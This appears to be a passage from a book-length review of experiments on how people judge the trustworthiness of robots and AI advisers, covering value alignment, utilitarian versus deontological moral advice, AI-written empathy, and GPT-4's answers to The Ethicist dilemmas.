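Families will form an impression of a robot from what it does, how it talks and the fact that it is a robot. Few will ask to see its log or a proof about its decision procedure. Researchers usually measure this impression by asking people how trustworthy an adviser seems, which shows how much trust people feel but not whether it is justified.

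Most of these experiments also vary only what a piece of advice recommends, how it sounds or whom researchers credit with it, not how the machine reached it. Participants rarely learn how the machine reached its answer. The results are therefore mainly evidence of what people assume about a machine's reasons and mechanism, and much less of how they would react if they knew them.

### Robots that seem to share one's values

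Chhogyal and colleagues assumed in their formula that agents with more values in common should trust each other more. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested whether people trust a software agent more when its values are closer to their own. Their 89 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers ranked each participant's ten values and gave them five agents. The first promoted the participant's top two values, the second the next two, and so on.

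Participants then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added remarks expressing its two values. For example, an agent that stood for security and self-direction let the participant choose the equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper over to the police. After hearing each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

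The design did not work as planned, because participants thought the second agent was more like them than the first was. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect the setting was part of the reason. Someone who prizes self-direction in general may care more about security when there is a kidnapper inside. Skimina and colleagues' distinction between value traits and value states would predict this.

Participants still put more trust in the agents they saw as similar, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. This correlation is substantial, but the influence could run in either direction. Someone who likes an agent's advice may, for that reason, both credit it with good values and call it trustworthy.

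Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, changed what a robot was actually trying to achieve. In their task, a person searches a series of buildings, and the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Waiting for the vehicle takes time, but going in without it costs health if there is a threat inside. The person and the robot each combine the two losses in a weighted sum, as the first care robot did:

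cost = health weight × health lost + time weight × time lost

Bhat and colleagues began with simulated people who judged outcomes using two weights that add up to 1. Their trust rose whenever a recommendation turned out best by those weights and fell whenever it didn't. A mismatch between the machine's weights and the person's lowered trust considerably when threats were common, but had little effect when they were rare.

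The difference in values matters only when there is a threat. In an empty building, waiting turns out to have been a waste of time whatever the weights. In a building with a threat, suppose that going in unprotected loses 10 units of health and waiting loses 10 units of time. A person with a health weight of 0.7 counts a loss of 7 for going in unprotected and 3 for waiting, while a robot with a health weight of 0.3 counts 3 for going in and 7 for waiting.

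In the simulation, trust was generally low when a very cautious person had an equally cautious robot, even though their values matched. The robot chose what was best on average, but the person judged it by the outcome, so its caution looked excessive when a building turned out to be empty.

In the experiment with real people, 24 students each completed three missions, with a different version of the robot each time. The experiment tested only high risk, with threats in 23 of 40 buildings, so the finding about low risk comes only from simulation.

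| Robot | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the student shares its weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learns the student's weights but pursues its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Adopts the weights it has learned | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

The students trusted the third robot about one standard deviation more than the others, a large effect, although the differences in performance were small enough to be due to chance. They did not know which robot they had, so they must have been responding to its advice, which reflected their own values. Bhat and colleagues point out that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task. A care robot could win its client's trust in the same way, by learning to give the ice as little weight as he does.

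A robot can also talk as if it cared about human values without deciding any differently. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, 17 people chose keywords for sets of pictures, heard two robots give scripted answers, and could then change their own answers. Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One robot related them to human life, responding to a picture of a mother and daughter by saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other commented on visual details such as pastel colours.

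Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the first robot as the one aware of values. They rated it more loyal than the other robot, by 4.29 to 3.82 on a six-point scale, and looked at it more while it described a picture. But they did not rely on it significantly more. They changed their answer 2.8% of the time when it alone disagreed with them, and 1.0% of the time when only the other robot did. When both robots disagreed, they changed it 22.7% of the time. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect from talk of values, but being outnumbered clearly influenced people more.

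### Reading character from a verdict

People also judge others' values from their moral verdicts. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016) told participants about two people who had considered the footbridge dilemma. One said it was better to save five lives than one. The other said that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the second person as more trustworthy, and they also trusted such people more in a game where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return.

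This inference makes some sense, because someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save more lives might sacrifice a friend for the same reason. Participants distrusted a utilitarian less if that person had found the decision very difficult. They also preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even if that meant breaking a moral norm, over someone who kept every rule no matter what harm it did.

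Trust also depends on the decision-maker's role. In later work by Everett and colleagues, participants saw people who put the greater good ahead of personal ties as worse friends but better political leaders. A family might therefore want different verdicts from a companion robot and from a system that allocates hospital beds.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked whether people judge machines the way they judge other people. They ran four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, each person read advice from either two human experts or two AI advisers. The wording was almost identical whether the advisers were human or AI.

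Participants trusted the AI advisers less in both experiments, with small standardised effects of 0.12 and 0.29. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues and would blame someone more for following its advice. Still, they tended to rate their trust in the AI advisers above the midpoint of the scale.

The effect of utilitarian advice on trust depended on the dilemma. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when a death was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find people in hiding. They trusted these advisers more when the death was a side effect, such as diverting poison gas from a room with several people to a room with one. In the side-effect dilemmas, 70% of participants favoured the utilitarian choice themselves.

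Agreement with the advice explained much of the difference in trust. After Myers and Everett adjusted for it, participants still trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of dilemma, but the standardised effect was only 0.09. The effect of agreement was 0.48 in dilemmas where the harm was a side effect and 0.58 in those where it was a means.

The second experiment replaced the side-effect cases with dilemmas about helping. In one, an engineer can spend a week building houses for charity or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less overall than non-utilitarian ones, with a standardised effect of 0.42. After adjustment for participants' agreement with the advice, this difference disappeared in the dilemmas about helping but remained in those about killing, where it was smaller for AI advisers than for human ones. People may object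 less to cold calculation from a machine because they expect it. Participants were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice.

When participants agreed with a human adviser's verdict, they tended to expect that they would agree with that adviser again on a different problem. They were less inclined to expect this after agreeing with an AI, as though it had been right by luck. That worry is sensible for a machine like the robot with the timer, but participants knew no more about how the human adviser had decided. They presumably relied on what they know of people to guess how the human had decided, which they couldn't do for the AI.

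In the last experiment, 377 people judged four advisers without being told which were human. In the dilemma, a gunman will blow up a workplace unless an employee kills a colleague. In one version, a man had to decide and five other lives were at stake. Another version had a woman decide instead, and a third put about 1,000 lives at stake. One adviser always recommended killing and another never did. A third recommended it only when 1,000 lives were at stake, and the fourth only when a woman had to decide.

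Participants placed the most trust in the adviser that never recommended killing, and the least in the one whose advice depended on the employee's sex. They did not clearly trust the adviser that responded to the number of lives more than the one that always recommended killing. Yet they agreed with the answers of the adviser that responded to the number of lives about as much as with those of the adviser that never recommended killing.

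This experiment comes closest to testing whether people trust an adviser that shares their reasons, and the result is discouraging because an adviser that changes its answer for a good reason can look inconsistent. The participants were not necessarily mistaken, since refusing to kill, however many lives it would save, is a respectable moral position. But a care robot that shares a good carer's reasons has to change its answers when the facts change, and a neighbour who saw only that it opened the door one day and not the next might trust it less.

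Participants also guessed which adviser was most likely to be an AI, and 48.5% chose the one that always recommended killing. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. But his participants saw at most a verdict and a sentence of justification, so they had to guess at the reasoning.

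Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, found that people trusted advisers more when they gave utilitarian advice. In their story, a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it towards a single miner. Advisers who recommended diverting the train scored 4.66 for trust on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.92 for those who recommended against it. This fits Myers and Everett's unadjusted ratings, since the single miner's death is a side effect of diverting the train.

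Starr and colleagues also separated moral trust, in someone's ethics and sincerity, from capacity trust, in their reliability and skill. Robots scored well below humans on moral trust (3.66 versus 4.55) but about the same on capacity trust. People seem to draw something like Roff and Danks's distinction when they judge a robot. However, the researchers excluded 39% of the participants who had read about a robot, because those participants rejected the idea of blaming one. The rest were probably more willing than most people to treat a robot as a moral adviser.

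### The same words from a person and a machine

Researchers can isolate the effect of a message's source by keeping the words the same. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. AI had generated the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs.

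Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants valued a reply less if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. When they wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

Anat Perry, one of the researchers, proposes in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that genuine empathy changes what we expect of a relationship, including how close the other person is and how committed they will be in future. We learn less about this from empathy that takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced. Suppose the daughter receives a kind message on the evening her father falls. If an old friend wrote it, she can guess that the friend will also visit him in hospital. If the friend had a chatbot write it,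 she can infer much less from the same words.

On this account, people miss a sign of commitment in a machine's sympathy. Having a human brain isn't enough to provide that sign, since the friend who used the chatbot has one too. If Perry is right, sympathy that a call-centre worker reads from a script should also lose value. A machine's sympathy might regain some value if the machine could make and keep commitments, but people who want someone to share their feelings would still find it lacking.

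People can prefer a human source and still like a machine's words better. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 effects in which people rated AI-written text as more empathic than human text by about half a standard deviation. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a human and an AI, then saw a reply that really came from the source they chose. Across four studies, they chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher.

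Participants even thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. So if people prefer humans because empathy signals commitment, wording that seems to have taken effort isn't enough to signal it. Selection may partly explain the AI's higher ratings, since people who often choose the AI may be those who like what it writes.

The disadvantage of an AI label can cancel out the advantage of AI wording. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the responses were accurately labeled.

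Sometimes it hardly matters whether people are told that advice came from a person or an AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They used advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the texts that sounded most human. They told participants that a person or an AI had written the advice, regardless of who had.

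In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on ratings of quality or of any kind of empathy. Many people may not have taken it in, since the researchers excluded another 288 who misremembered their instructions. In the second, with 500 participants, the label appeared with an icon on every page. An AI label lowered ratings of the advice's quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08. Both drops were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The real author affected quality ratings more than the label did. GPT-4's advice was rated higher by 0.41 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second.

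These participants judged advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants received replies about their own situations. Perry's account could explain why the label mattered less here, since a bystander has no relationship with whoever wrote the advice to worry about. But the experiments also used different texts and measures of empathy, and nobody has yet tested which of these differences explains the weaker effect.

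### The Ethicist and GPT-4

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from readers of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4 wrote its own answers after seeing one example of Appiah's style. The researchers divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five dilemmas.

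| What participants saw | What they chose | Choices favouring the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The adviser they would prefer | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 46.3% |

Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) concludes that the more people are exposed to AI's guidance, the more they trust it. The figures don't establish this, because each group contained different people and the question changed after the first group. Someone might find GPT-4's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human next time. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may explain part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%.

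The other two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so comparing them is a fair test of the effect of naming the sources. Naming them moved about 7% of choices to the human. Terwiesch suggests in the Wharton article that people want advice from "somebody who has suffered, who has loved, who has experienced life", which means an adviser who decides the way humans do, feelings included. If that preference explains the difference, it changed only a small share of choices once people could see both answers.

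Reading the answers did not always make participants favour GPT-4 more, and in four of the dilemmas they favoured it less. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move unattended gear on a beach, and Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

There is some evidence that the AI's advice deserved its good ratings. In an earlier pilot, the researchers asked 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics to judge the advice without knowing its source. Those who compared the two answers chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, though the group was too small to show which was better. All the dilemmas came from letters whose writers had already picked out the relevant facts, so they did not test whether a model can do this itself, a skill that Kilov and colleagues found weaker in some models.

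### Taking advice from an adviser one distrusts

People don't always act on their distrust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet their judgements tended to move towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

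Machines' advice may influence people about as much without reasons as with them. *Justification optional* describes an experiment in which 1,269 people received advice about a moral dilemma, with or without an argument. They accepted the advice no more readily when it included an argument, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser.

Low trust may therefore protect people less than they expect. The daughter could sincerely say she would never take moral advice from a robot. But if it told her, without saying why, that her father should have his walk, she might still become a little more willing to let him go.
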